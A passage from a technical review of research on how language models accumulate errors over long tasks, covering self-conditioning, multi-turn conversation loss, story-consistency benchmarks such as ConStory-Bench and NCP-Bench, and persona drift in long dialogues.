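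Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic work, where a step may not have a single right answer. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the task failed. They found something similar to self-conditioning in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (an online shopping task), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These rough estimates come from reading the runs, so they are less convincing than the running-sum result, which relied on planted errors.

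### What reasoning changed

The Qwen3 models did not self-condition when their reasoning mode was on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for getting the task right, which may weaken their habit of continuing earlier patterns. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may approach each turn more independently. The models did not refer to their earlier answers in their written reasoning, which supports the second explanation.

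Simpler measures were less effective. Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step didn't remove the effect. Telling models to check their previous total helped the Gemma models at first, but the checking used up their context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, but this task is especially suited to that method because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

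The success with reasoning may not carry over fully to stories, for a similar reason. In the running-sum task, the user's messages contain everything needed to recompute the total, so a model can ignore its own earlier answers without losing information. Nora's age is recorded only in the model's own chapters, so the model can't protect itself from errors there by ignoring what it wrote.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could do in a single turn by giving it a long list of words and asking only for the final sum. They looked for the longest list on which it was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six words. With written reasoning, the limit was over 100 words for DeepSeek-R1, 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5.

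If the simple formula held here, Claude Sonnet 4 would have a step accuracy of about 99.95% and GPT-5 about 99.99%. A difference of four hundredths of a percentage point would account for a fivefold difference in task length. The calculation is only illustrative, because a correct final sum doesn't prove that every step was correct, and the models may have corrected mistakes along the way.

These are 2025 figures for models that have since been replaced, and comparable figures for the models of late 2026 don't seem to be public. Sinha and colleagues argue that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient, because a real agent chooses among many actions and often has several good plans. Their measure of task accuracy also gives no credit for correcting a mistake. Because a model could, in theory, learn to add a long list in parallel instead of step by step,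 they repeated the single-turn test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and found a similar pattern. They describe their results as observations about current models that further training might change.

### When one step blocks the rest

An obvious way to try to prevent self-conditioning is to give the model a fresh context at every step, containing only the current state of the task, so that it has no old errors to copy. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this in *LEAD* on two puzzles, with the solution strategy for each given in the prompt. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of $n$ pieces have to swap sides along a line, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.

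Separating the steps generally helped, but it also left the model unable to recover from earlier errors. A model that receives a wrong position, with no memory of how it arose, continues from there. If errors are rare and scattered, the usual safeguard is a vote, in which the model does each step several times and the software keeps the most common answer. This suits Tower of Hanoi, where OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step, even in puzzles with 4,095 moves.

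In Checkers Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. Voting makes errors on these steps more likely. If a model gives the right move 40% of the time and one particular wrong move 60% of the time, a vote over many tries will almost certainly pick the wrong move. Average step accuracy barely reflects this problem, because 194 perfect steps and one such step still average 99.7%.

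With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of the puzzles with 16 pieces on each side, which take 288 moves, but none of those with 15 on each side, which take only 255. The shorter puzzle contained steps that it consistently got wrong. Other models had trouble with largely different steps, so the difficulty seems to depend more on how a given model handles particular positions than on the puzzle itself.

Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD) restores a little of the model's context. When the votes on a move disagree, the model plays out eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and the software compares the disputed move across these sequences. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise the move. On puzzles with 13 pieces a side, o4-mini's success rate rose from 0% with voting to 76% with LEAD. GPT-5.2's rose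 from 0% to 100% on puzzles with 15 pieces a side.

The experiments also showed a helpful form of self-conditioning. When GPT-5.2 got the first move of a sequence right, it tended to get the following ones right as well, and o4-mini showed a weaker version of the same effect. Earlier text can make later moves more or less accurate, so clearing the context removes some help along with the harm.

### Early guesses in conversation

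People often start a conversation with a vague request and fill in the details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this by splitting tasks with complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one task, Jay wants 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, but the correct answer with melting included is five.

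The study tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on six kinds of task, from writing code to summarizing documents. Laban and colleagues summarize the result as a fall in performance from about 90% with the full instructions to 65% when the information came in pieces. The average relative fall across all models and tasks was 39%. When the models got all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording didn't cause the fall. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance fell with only two turns.

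Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times, which let them split the fall in scores into lost ability and increased unreliability. They define ability (which they call aptitude) as the score at the 90th percentile, close to a model's best run, and unreliability as the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, but unreliability rose by 112%, leaving about 50 points between a good run and a bad one on a typical task. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they did depended on how the conversation went. Even with the temperature set to zero, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had a gap of around 30 points.

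Much of the damage seems to come from answering too soon. On the code and mathematics tasks, models that first attempted a full answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. The researchers didn't control when a model answered, so some of this difference may reflect the problems themselves. But answers also got longer with each attempt, and fully correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from complete instructions. This suggests that the models were patching their first version when they should have started again.

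The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost as much performance as the others. This is compatible with the running-sum results because that task gives the model every number, while the question about how long Jay needs leaves out details the model has to guess. Reasoning models wrote longer replies, which tend to contain more assumptions, and the models may then have mistaken their own assumptions for things the user had said. Reminders of what the user had said recovered only part of the loss.

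The simulated user was a language model that revealed exactly one fact per message, which real people don't do. Laban and colleagues checked 200 conversations by hand and found that simulation errors had disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%. They expect models to do worse in real conversations, because their simulated user never wandered off topic and always supplied everything the model needed by the end.

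### Staying consistent with a mistake

A model that answers "three hours" and then defends or patches that answer is being consistent. So is a model that reports a total of 75 instead of 57 and adds every later number to it correctly. Every later total is too high by 18, but each step after the first slip follows from the one before, so a check that compared those neighbouring steps would find nothing wrong.

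Carrying an old mistake forward is different from self-conditioning, where earlier errors lead to new ones. A model can repeat an old mistake without making another, and the new mistakes that self-conditioning causes can be about something unrelated. Both problems come from relying on earlier output, which also keeps a character's age the same from one chapter to the next. A model couldn't write a novel if it ignored its earlier text, but it would never recover from a bad start if it always deferred to that text. It needs some way to tell which parts of the text to trust.

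*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, concludes that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to find. If that is right, the mistakes a very good model still makes could be the ones it is least likely to abandon.

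Sticking to a mistake is a failure when the task has a right answer outside the conversation, as a sum or a customer's request does. Fiction mostly has no such answer, so if the outline says a character is 39 and the first chapter accidentally says 45, it may be best to keep her at 45 for the rest of the book.

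## Contradictions in long stories

Errors are harder to count in a novel than in a running sum, because a chapter has no single right answer. It only has to fit the chapters before it, so someone has to compare them to find contradictions. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this on a large scale, and their results seem hard to reconcile. In one, the best model wrote 9,000-word stories with about one detected error for every eleven stories. In the other, more than half of the best model's stories had broken down after twenty short turns.

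### Two thousand requests for a story

In March 2026, Li and colleagues published ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write each request from a story in one of seven public collections. One request is for a story about a dog with pancreatitis who has to give up table scraps, and another is for a longer version of an anecdote about meeting a bull moose during a pizza delivery in rural Alaska. Of the 2,000 requests, 751 give the model little more than a premise, 432 ask it to continue an opening, 422 ask it to expand an outline, and 395 ask it to fill in the middle between a given beginning and end.

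The benchmark sorts errors into five categories with 19 subtypes:

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | conflicting dates, conflicting durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, faulty cause and effect, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | contradictory memories, knowledge the character couldn't have, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities |
| World and setting | broken rules of the world, broken social norms, shifting geography |
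| Facts and details | changed appearance, confused names, mismatched numbers |
| Narration and style | confused point of view, inconsistent tone, shifts in style |

Nora's age would count as a mismatched number. Her shyness is harder to classify because there is no subtype for personality. The published example of a shy student who calls herself the most amazing person in the room is listed under narration and style. The benchmark therefore provides much information about errors in ages, dates and names, but little about whether characters keep their temperament.

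The checker is the judge described earlier, which also runs on o4-mini. It works in four stages. It first extracts suspicious passages, using separate instructions for each category. It then compares the passages in pairs, records the evidence and type of each error, and compiles the results into a report with a fixed format.

Readers can check the verdicts against the quotations. One published example is a clear contradiction, since Dorian has blue eyes in paragraph 6 but he and his twin have matching emerald ones in paragraph 17. Two others are debatable. In one, a narrator has been hitchhiking since "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later tells someone he has been doing it for about six years. The checker read the first line as meaning he had hitchhiked for ten years. But a man who set out in 1990 would have been travelling for six years in 1996, so the lines conflict only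 if the conversation takes place later than that. In the other, a musician lives beneath a ruined opera house that is "alive with anticipation" in a later passage. That passage begins "It happened on a night when", which could well introduce a flashback.

### Errors per 10,000 words

Longer stories offer more chances for error, so Li and colleagues divide by length. For a story with $e$ errors and $w$ words,

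$$\text{error density} = \frac{e}{w/10{,}000}$$

A system's score is the average density of its stories.

| System | Errors per 10,000 words | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| SuperWriter | 0.674 | 6,036 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
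| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 | 0.84 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were only a seventh as long, so a fair comparison requires dividing errors by story length.

The scores above 3 need some caution because all the systems in that range averaged well under 2,000 words when asked for at least 8,000, so they mostly failed to write a long story. Averaging the densities also gives very short texts a lot of weight, since one error in a 500-word fragment counts as 20 per 10,000 words. LongAlign averaged 0.20 errors in 1,624 words, or about 1.2 per 10,000, which is a third of its official score.

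Li and colleagues offer a second measure that rewards length. It gives each story a quality score,

$$Q = \frac{w}{1+e}$$

and ranks all the systems by $Q$ on each request. An error-free story of 8,000 words then beats an error-free story of 800, although both have a density of zero. Sonnet 4.5 overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro on this ranking because it wrote much longer stories. The formula is generous to length, though. A story of 10,000 words with one error ties with a perfect story of 5,000, and not every reader would accept that trade.

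Most models made more errors when they had to invent the whole story from a premise. Sonnet 4.5's error density was 0.67 on those requests and 0.39 when it continued a given opening. An opening or outline settles some facts in advance and keeps them in the context. GPT-5 was an exception and did worst when both the beginning and the end were fixed, perhaps because the middle then has to be consistent with both.

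SuperWriter and DOME are writing systems that call a model many times for one story. SuperWriter plans, drafts and refines, while DOME revises its outline as it writes and stores the story's events and relationships in a database. Neither came close to GPT-5. The results don't show whether the extra steps helped, because Li and colleagues did not report how each system's underlying model performs on its own.

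Two later studies made that comparison, with different results. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, ran DOME on two newer models. DOME's error density was higher than that of a single call to the same model, by 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 43% with GPT-5.6 Luna, but it wrote only 20 stories per model because it was so expensive to run. Two other systems, which write chapter by chapter from a fixed outline and carry forward notes on the story so far, had lower densities than a single call with both models, though for one of them the difference with DeepSeek-V4-Flash was tiny. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, tested four other multi-step systems on four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. All four had higher densities than a single call with every model, and so did the researchers' own system, which they had designed to carry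 decisions from one stage to the next.

When extra steps do harm, a likely reason is that a single call keeps the whole story in context, while a multi-step system passes only part of it to each step. If the summary for chapter nine leaves out Nora's age, the model writing that chapter has to make one up. The information a system passes on may therefore matter more than the number of steps. Splitting the work is hard to avoid for a full-length novel, because few models will write one in a single call.

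### Where the contradictions fall

For both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, more than four-fifths of the errors the checker categorized involved facts or timelines. Wan and Chen, who used a different judge and newer models, also found these two categories to be the most common. When their models wrote a story in a single call, mismatched numbers were the most common subtype. Wrong ages, dates and sums of money may be easier to catch than broken social norms, but the pattern also fits how models write. A wrong number usually reads as smoothly as the right one, so the surrounding text doesn't reveal the error.

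The number of errors grows roughly linearly with the length of the story, as it would if error density were constant. Errors could have grown faster, because the number of sentence pairs that could contradict each other grows with the square of the length. The correlation between length and errors was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.478 for Sonnet 4.5. These figures measure how closely the stories fit a line, so the model with the lower correlation could still have the steeper line. They also compare long stories with short ones, so they don't prove that errors arrive evenly within a single story. *ConWriter* (2026) even found that some models had a lower error density at 12,000 words than at 3,000, which suggests that a few errors become diluted when a longer story otherwise stays coherent.

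Li and colleagues also recorded where in the story each fact and its contradiction appear, as a percentage of the story's length.

| Type of error | Position of fact | Position of contradiction | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 20.4% | 39.2% | 31.0% |
| Dates and seasons | 22.6% | 48.9% | 29.7% |
| Characters' memories | 21.8% | 38.2% | 25.4% |
| Numbers | 23.4% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Rules of the world | 23.7% | 39.4% | 23.4% |
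| Names | 21.6% | 34.4% | 23.3% |
| Point of view | 13.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% |

(The gaps are larger than the differences between the two positions because the checker sometimes recorded the later passage as the fact.)

In a story of 9,000 words, the conflicting passages are on average about 2,800 words apart for errors in geography and about 420 for errors in point of view. A checker could catch a slip from "she" to "I" by comparing neighbouring paragraphs, but would have to go back several scenes to notice that the river has moved to the other side of town.

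Li and colleagues describe the contradictions as clustering 40% to 60% of the way through a story, although most of the averages in the table are a little lower. This is earlier than one might expect, because if two conflicting statements were equally likely to fall anywhere, the later one would come two-thirds of the way through on average. Perhaps opening chapters contain more facts that can be contradicted, since that is where writers introduce people and places. Or the checker may read the end of a story less thoroughly than the beginning. Either explanation would fit the positions, so they are poor evidence that a writer can be less careful in the final chapters.

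### Uncertainty as a warning sign

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If the model gives "45" and "39" a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives "45" a probability of 99% and "39" 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Li and colleagues tested two small open models and found that average entropy was higher in passages with errors than over the whole text, by 19% for Qwen3-4B and 12% for Qwen3-30B.

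They conclude that models tend to make these errors when uncertain, and they propose having the software stop whenever entropy passes a threshold and check the new sentence against the earlier text. This is attractive because the probabilities used to calculate entropy are available while the model is writing, before the error has had any consequences.

But nobody has shown that the alarm would work. Li and colleagues compared errors with the whole text, and passages with errors are full of names, numbers and places, which are harder to predict than ordinary prose even when they are right. A fair test would compare wrong ages with correct ages. They also didn't report how often a threshold would raise a false alarm. A 12% increase in average entropy could easily be hidden by normal variation within a story, where high entropy often means only that the story could go several ways. A model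 could also assign a high probability to the wrong age for Nora.

Some kinds of error also tend to occur in the same story. Factual errors had a correlation of 0.30 with characterization errors and 0.26 with errors about the world, while style errors were almost unrelated to the rest. These correlations are weak. They were also calculated across all the models together, so they may partly reflect that weaker models make more errors of several kinds.

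### How much the checker misses

The checker's count is useful only if it finds most of the errors. A Qwen3 model wrote the test stories with 200 planted errors in each category, and the checker found 550 of the 1,000. It found 63% of the errors in facts and details, its best category, and 35% of those in narration and style, its worst. It also reported 72 errors that were not among those planted.

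Two professional web novelists who looked for the same errors found 17.1% of them according to the paper's text, or 13.9% on average according to its table. The comparison is weak because the writers earned a dollar per story and each finished all 200 in two days. If the stories were close to the benchmark's usual length, each writer would have had to read more than 800,000 words a day, which is too much to read carefully. The result shows that the checker is better than hurried skimming, but it is little evidence of what a careful editor would find.

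Since the checker misses almost half of the planted errors, the published densities are probably too low. A rough correction multiplies the number of reported errors by the checker's precision (the share of its reports that are right, 0.884) and divides by its recall (the share of errors it finds, 0.550). For a novel of 100,000 words at a constant density, GPT-5 would then make

$$0.113 \times 10 \times \frac{0.884}{0.550} \approx 1.8$$

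errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 8.4. If the errors fell independently, roughly one in six of GPT-5's novels would have none at all, and practically none of Sonnet's would be free of them.

This calculation is only an illustration. The 72 false alarms amount to 0.36 per story, four times the total errors per story that the checker reported for GPT-5. Its precision on GPT-5's stories must therefore be different, and could be much worse, since real errors are rare there. Some of the 72 may also have been genuine errors that Qwen made by accident. On the other hand, errors planted on purpose may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

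The test shows that o4-mini, the small 2025 model behind the checker, can recognize the kind of contradictions that larger models produce when they write. Recognizing them is easier than avoiding them while writing. In the pairing stage, the checker receives the two passages side by side with a direct question about them, whereas a model in the middle of writing chapter nine gets no such question. Similarly, GPT-4o wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, then recognized the problem as soon as someone asked.

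### A stricter judge

Wan and Chen measured the same kind of stories again in September 2026. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote stories of about 10,000 words in a single call, the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, flagged 8.0 contradictions per 10,000 words, about 70 times the density Li and colleagues had reported for GPT-5. Most of the difference probably comes from the judging, since it is very unlikely that the newer model is that much worse.

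Part of this comes from how errors are counted. Wan and Chen found that the code released with ConStory-Bench counts the subtypes with at least one error, so five wrong ages in a story count once. Counted that way, Luna's density was 5.4, which is still very high. The judge's instructions made a bigger difference. The new judge has to report contradictions in marked chapters, and marking every chapter of a short story nearly tripled the number of reports compared with marking none. Wan and Chen checked the reports on 20 stories by hand. The share that were genuine hardly changed, while the share of known errors that the judge found rose from about 38% to about 91%.

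The stricter judge also overcounts. When the researchers planted a single contradiction, the judge typically reported it under about four subtypes. They also planted pairs of statements that agreed, and the judge reported a quarter of these as the kind of contradiction it was looking for. So 8.0 is too high a count of separate errors, and 0.113 is probably too low.

*MUSE*, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge, again reports low densities, 0.193 for GPT-5.4 and 0.067 for GPT-5.5. If its 38 stories averaged 9,000 words, the GPT-5.5 score comes from two or three errors in total. Densities for two OpenAI models from the same year differ by a factor of more than a hundred in different papers, mostly because different models judged the stories. Comparisons within one study can still be informative, but densities from different papers can't be compared.

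Wan and Chen also tested whether contradictions occur at a constant density, as the calculation for a whole novel assumes. Giving a judge the whole novel doesn't work. In a trial with novels of 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words, the judge reported 3.7, 6.8 and 9.3 contradictions. The density appeared to fall by half between the shortest and longest novels, probably because the judge could not list everything in so long a text.

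The researchers therefore had the judge read the entire novel but report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. With this method, the judge found all 120 contradictions they had planted, even when the conflicting passages were about 101,000 words apart. The planted statements were blunt, though, so the judge may still miss subtler contradictions.

The models wrote these novels chapter by chapter, using an outline and a running summary. Between 10,000 and 100,000 words, the density of contradictions rose by 25% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 28% for GPT-5.6 Luna, excluding abandoned plot threads, which the judge counted over the whole novel. Assuming a constant density is therefore reasonable, if slightly optimistic. The density itself matters much more than its increase. At the rate this judge reported for the end of Luna's novels, a full novel would contain about 74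 contradictions. Even if the judge had counted each one four times, there would be about 19, ten times the estimate for GPT-5.

### Narrating for a difficult player

Ma and colleagues' benchmark for narrative commitment preservation, NCP-Bench (August 2026), contains 100 interactive stories, each based on a film. The narrator can't decide alone what happens next, because a difficult player keeps trying to break the story.

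The fact ledger starts with about 17 short statements on average. For *Iron Man*, it records that Tony Stark is at a weapons demonstration in Afghanistan and that he hasn't started building any armour. Negative facts like the second matter because players like to skip ahead. The opening ledger contains only what the player's character could know at that moment.

The narrator must also respect about a dozen commitments, which stay fixed throughout the game. An *invariant* must hold during some part of the story. For example, the terrorists must not learn about the armour while Stark is secretly building it. An *ordering* commitment requires one event to come before another, such as Stark's capture before his forced labour in the workshop. An *achievement* is a goal that the story must reach, such as the player obtaining a piece of evidence. If the player opens with "I activate my Mark I armor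 and fly away" and the narrator accepts this, the reply contradicts the ledger and breaks an ordering commitment.

Gemini 2.5 Flash audits every reply. It lists the facts that the reply adds or makes obsolete, then checks for conflicts with the ledger, the commitments, and the player's action. The narrator may block an action but has to acknowledge it and explain the outcome. In the *Casino Royale* game, the player pointed out two suspects to security, and the narrator made both of them vanish as if they had never been there. If the audit finds a conflict, the model checks it again to rule out a false alarm. A confirmed conflict ends the run. Otherwise the game continues with the updated ledger, for up to 100 turns.

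| Narrator | Average turns | Conflict with facts | Conflict with commitments | Conflict with player's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of runs, and one run can end with several conflicts at once.

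If GPT-5.2's chance of avoiding a conflict were the same on every turn, its 42% survival after 20 turns would put that chance at $0.42^{1/20}$, or about 95.8%, and only 1.3% of runs would last 100 turns. The paper's curves roughly match this pattern. Survival for most models is close to zero well before the end, and 3.5% of all 600 runs reached turn 100 without a conflict.

For GPT-5.2, the constant rate predicts too many conflicts in later turns. It gives an average run of about 23 turns, while the real average was 33. The model's three conflict rates add up to 95%, so about five or more of its 100 runs seem to have ended without any conflict, where the formula predicts one. In the running-sum experiment, by contrast, models became less accurate as they went on. But the films differ in difficulty, and runs on the hard ones end early. The runs left at turn 50 are mostly on easy films, so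 their low conflict rate could hide a gradual decline in the model's consistency.

Some of the long runs also lasted because little happened in them. GPT-5.2 completed only 10% of the plot steps on average, compared with 15% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which failed much sooner. In the *Iron Man* game, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns but completed only one of 13 steps. A narrator that keeps Stark at the demonstration has few opportunities to contradict anything. This may also be why the older GPT-4o-mini outlasted several newer models.

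Ma and colleagues blame many of the failures on models having to reconstruct the state of the story from the transcript. This is hard to accept as the main cause, because the narrator's prompt, as they print it, already includes the current facts and commitments. When the narrator of *Alien* moved Captain Dallas off the bridge, the line that placed him there should have been in its context, but the model didn't apply it. The prompt may even have encouraged such errors, since it makes advancing the current plot step the narrator's highest priority.

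The original films may also cause contradictions. In the *Raiders of the Lost Ark* game, the hero's fear of snakes should stay hidden until a later scene, but the narrator used the hero's famous line about snakes in the opening temple. A model that knows the film well can draw on the film's story as well as the version in the ledger.

### Why the two benchmarks give such different impressions

Each of the narrator's replies is limited to 150 words, so 20 turns contain at most 3,000 words of narration. For 58% of GPT-5.2's runs to fail within that length, conflicts must occur about 2.9 times per 10,000 words. This is about 25 times the rate that Li and colleagues found for GPT-5, a slightly older model from the same company.

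Some of that gap comes from what counts as an error. ConStory-Bench has no player for the model to ignore and no list of secrets for it to reveal too soon. Only 40% of GPT-5.2's runs ended with a conflict of fact, the kind of error most like the one about Nora's age.

A model that writes a story alone can also avoid contradictions by leaving out details it can't reliably recall. If it has lost track of where Nora keeps the key, it can write a chapter without the key. In an interactive story, a player can ask for the key on any turn, and the model has to answer. GPT-4o-mini failed in most of its runs even when the player was cooperative.

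The NCP-Bench audit also checks much more closely, because it compares a 150-word reply with an explicit list of facts, while the ConStory-Bench checker has to find the facts itself in 9,000 words of prose. Wan and Chen's stricter judge reported even more conflicts per word than NCP-Bench did, in stories that a model wrote without a player. Much of the difference may therefore come from how many errors each checker finds rather than how many the models make.

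The two benchmarks also score errors differently, since ConStory-Bench averages them over all the text and NCP-Bench stops at the first one. By NCP-Bench's standard, at least 91% of GPT-5's short stories would reach the end without an error, but only about 16% of its novels would by the corrected estimate, even though the model makes errors at the same rate in both.

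## How an assigned character fades in conversation

Earlier lines in a story don't establish exactly how shy Nora should be, so research on character needs different standards from research on facts about ages and keys. Most research on character uses conversations instead of novels because a chatbot with a persona has to show its character across many replies, and researchers can pause the conversation at any point to test the chatbot.

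### Assigning a persona and measuring it

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned personas with system prompts that name a role, describe the character in a paragraph, and tell the model to speak from the character's perspective and never reveal that it is an AI. One role is Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model plays Gaston only as long as those couple of hundred words keep influencing its output.

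As in the guessing game described earlier, researchers can test this by putting a question to a copy of the conversation. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask the same questions before the conversation and again during it, then compute

$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

Here $A^{(0)}$ is the first answer, $A^{(t)}$ is the answer at turn $t$, and $E$ converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Identical answers score zero. The questions are about the character's concerns, emotions and motivations, and many of the characters are seeking advice. A character who arrives anxious and leaves calmer would count as drifting, even though the conversation explains the change.

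Personality questionnaires make it easier to compare models, but they record only what a model reports about its character, and in the ADHD studies those reports stayed stable while the behaviour faded. Other studies have a judge model rate the replies themselves. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had replies rated from 1 to 5 on knowledge (whether the reply fits the character's background), style (whether it fits the character's personality and values) and in-character consistency (whether it avoids mentioning prompts or language models). Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, instead trained classifiers on real court hearings and council meetings to recognize each speaker, then checked how often the classifiers recognized the simulated speakers in the first and last tenth of a simulated meeting.

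Researchers also need to run the same model with no persona to see what the character is turning into, because a falling score on any of these measures doesn't show this.

### Eight rounds between two chatbots

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Li and colleagues behind ConStory-Bench, published an early measurement in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They wrote 100 system prompts, some of which assigned a character while others set a language, an answer format or a fact to remember. They gave different prompts to two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds.

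One copy of the model might be told to reply only in French and the other to be full of joy. To test the French-speaking copy at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a fixed question, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?" A short program then estimated how likely the reply was to be in French.

In 200 conversations, the model followed its own prompt less and less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it could only infer from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 did better but still lost 10% of its score. The researchers also ran conversations in which the partner had no system prompt, and concluded that the partner's instructions weren't causing the decline.

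### The attention explanation

Li and colleagues suggest that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Inside the model, components called attention heads determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. A head scores every earlier token for relevance to the current one and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Any weight that goes to the latest message is therefore unavailable to the system prompt. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ at step $t$, and the first $|s|$ tokens are the system prompt, then the prompt's share is

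$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention weight on the prompt over 12 conversations in the smaller LLaMA2-7B. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies, after the partner had spoken. If a head spread its weights evenly, the share would instead fall with every added token, and a 100-token prompt would have 10% of the total when the context reached 1,000 tokens and 2.5% when it reached 4,000.

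They explain this geometrically. Inside the network, each token is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the prompt's tokens occupy a narrow cone of directions. The model's own output mixes directions already present, so it stays close to the cone, while a partner's message can introduce new ones. The proof holds only for a simplified network with several components removed. If it is roughly right for real networks, a novel written in a single call should suffer less from this problem than a conversation, because no partner's messages interrupt it.

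To test the idea, Li and colleagues changed the attention weights, replacing the prompt's share of attention $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. LLaMA2-chat-70B then kept to its prompts better. This shows that extra attention strengthens a prompt, but it does not prove that lost attention caused the drift, because a stronger prompt would also help if the model had drifted by copying its partner. Li and colleagues describe attention decay as a hypothesis that fits the timing of the drift.

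Later studies of drift mostly haven't measured attention, so their support is indirect. In the newer models that Leins and colleagues tested without reminders, observers' ratings of the ADHD personas fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a 54-point scale over 28 messages. After the eighth message, the fitted decline was about 2.4 points every four messages, which implies a drop of roughly 8 points between the fourth and eighth messages.

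A falling share of attention would produce a curve like this, because each new message is large relative to the context at first and small later. It would also fit the levelling off that Dongre and colleagues found in short conversations. But a change of topic, the rival explanation in the earlier ADHD studies, could produce the same curve.

It is harder to explain why the personas hardly faded in the scripted conversations of Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues. These conversations had as many turns as the free ones, and every turn brought in text from outside. If outside text weakened the prompt's influence regardless of its content, the personas should have faded in both kinds of conversation. However, attention weights depend on relevance, so a question about homework may direct the model back to the description of someone who can't finish homework. On this version of the account, the prompt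 loses influence when nothing in the latest message makes it relevant, rather than because the conversation gets longer.

### A hundred rounds as Gaston

When two models talk to each other, the partner's influence grows as the conversation gets longer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues replaced the second model with fixed lists of 102 user messages, so every model and persona received the same messages. They tested two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. The eight personas included Gaston, the vampire Lestat and the pregnant teenager Juno MacGuff.

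Each persona was tested in two kinds of dialogue. *Persona-directed* dialogues were interviews, with questions like "What is your favorite book or author?" *Goal-oriented* dialogues used requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The dialogues ran up to 110,000 tokens, a length few real conversations reach. They always fit in the model's context, so the persona description never dropped out.

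Running a new dialogue for every test question would have cost too much. The researchers instead cut off each finished dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full 102 rounds, and added the test questions at each cutoff. This let them ask Gaston the same question at the start and about every ten rounds after that.

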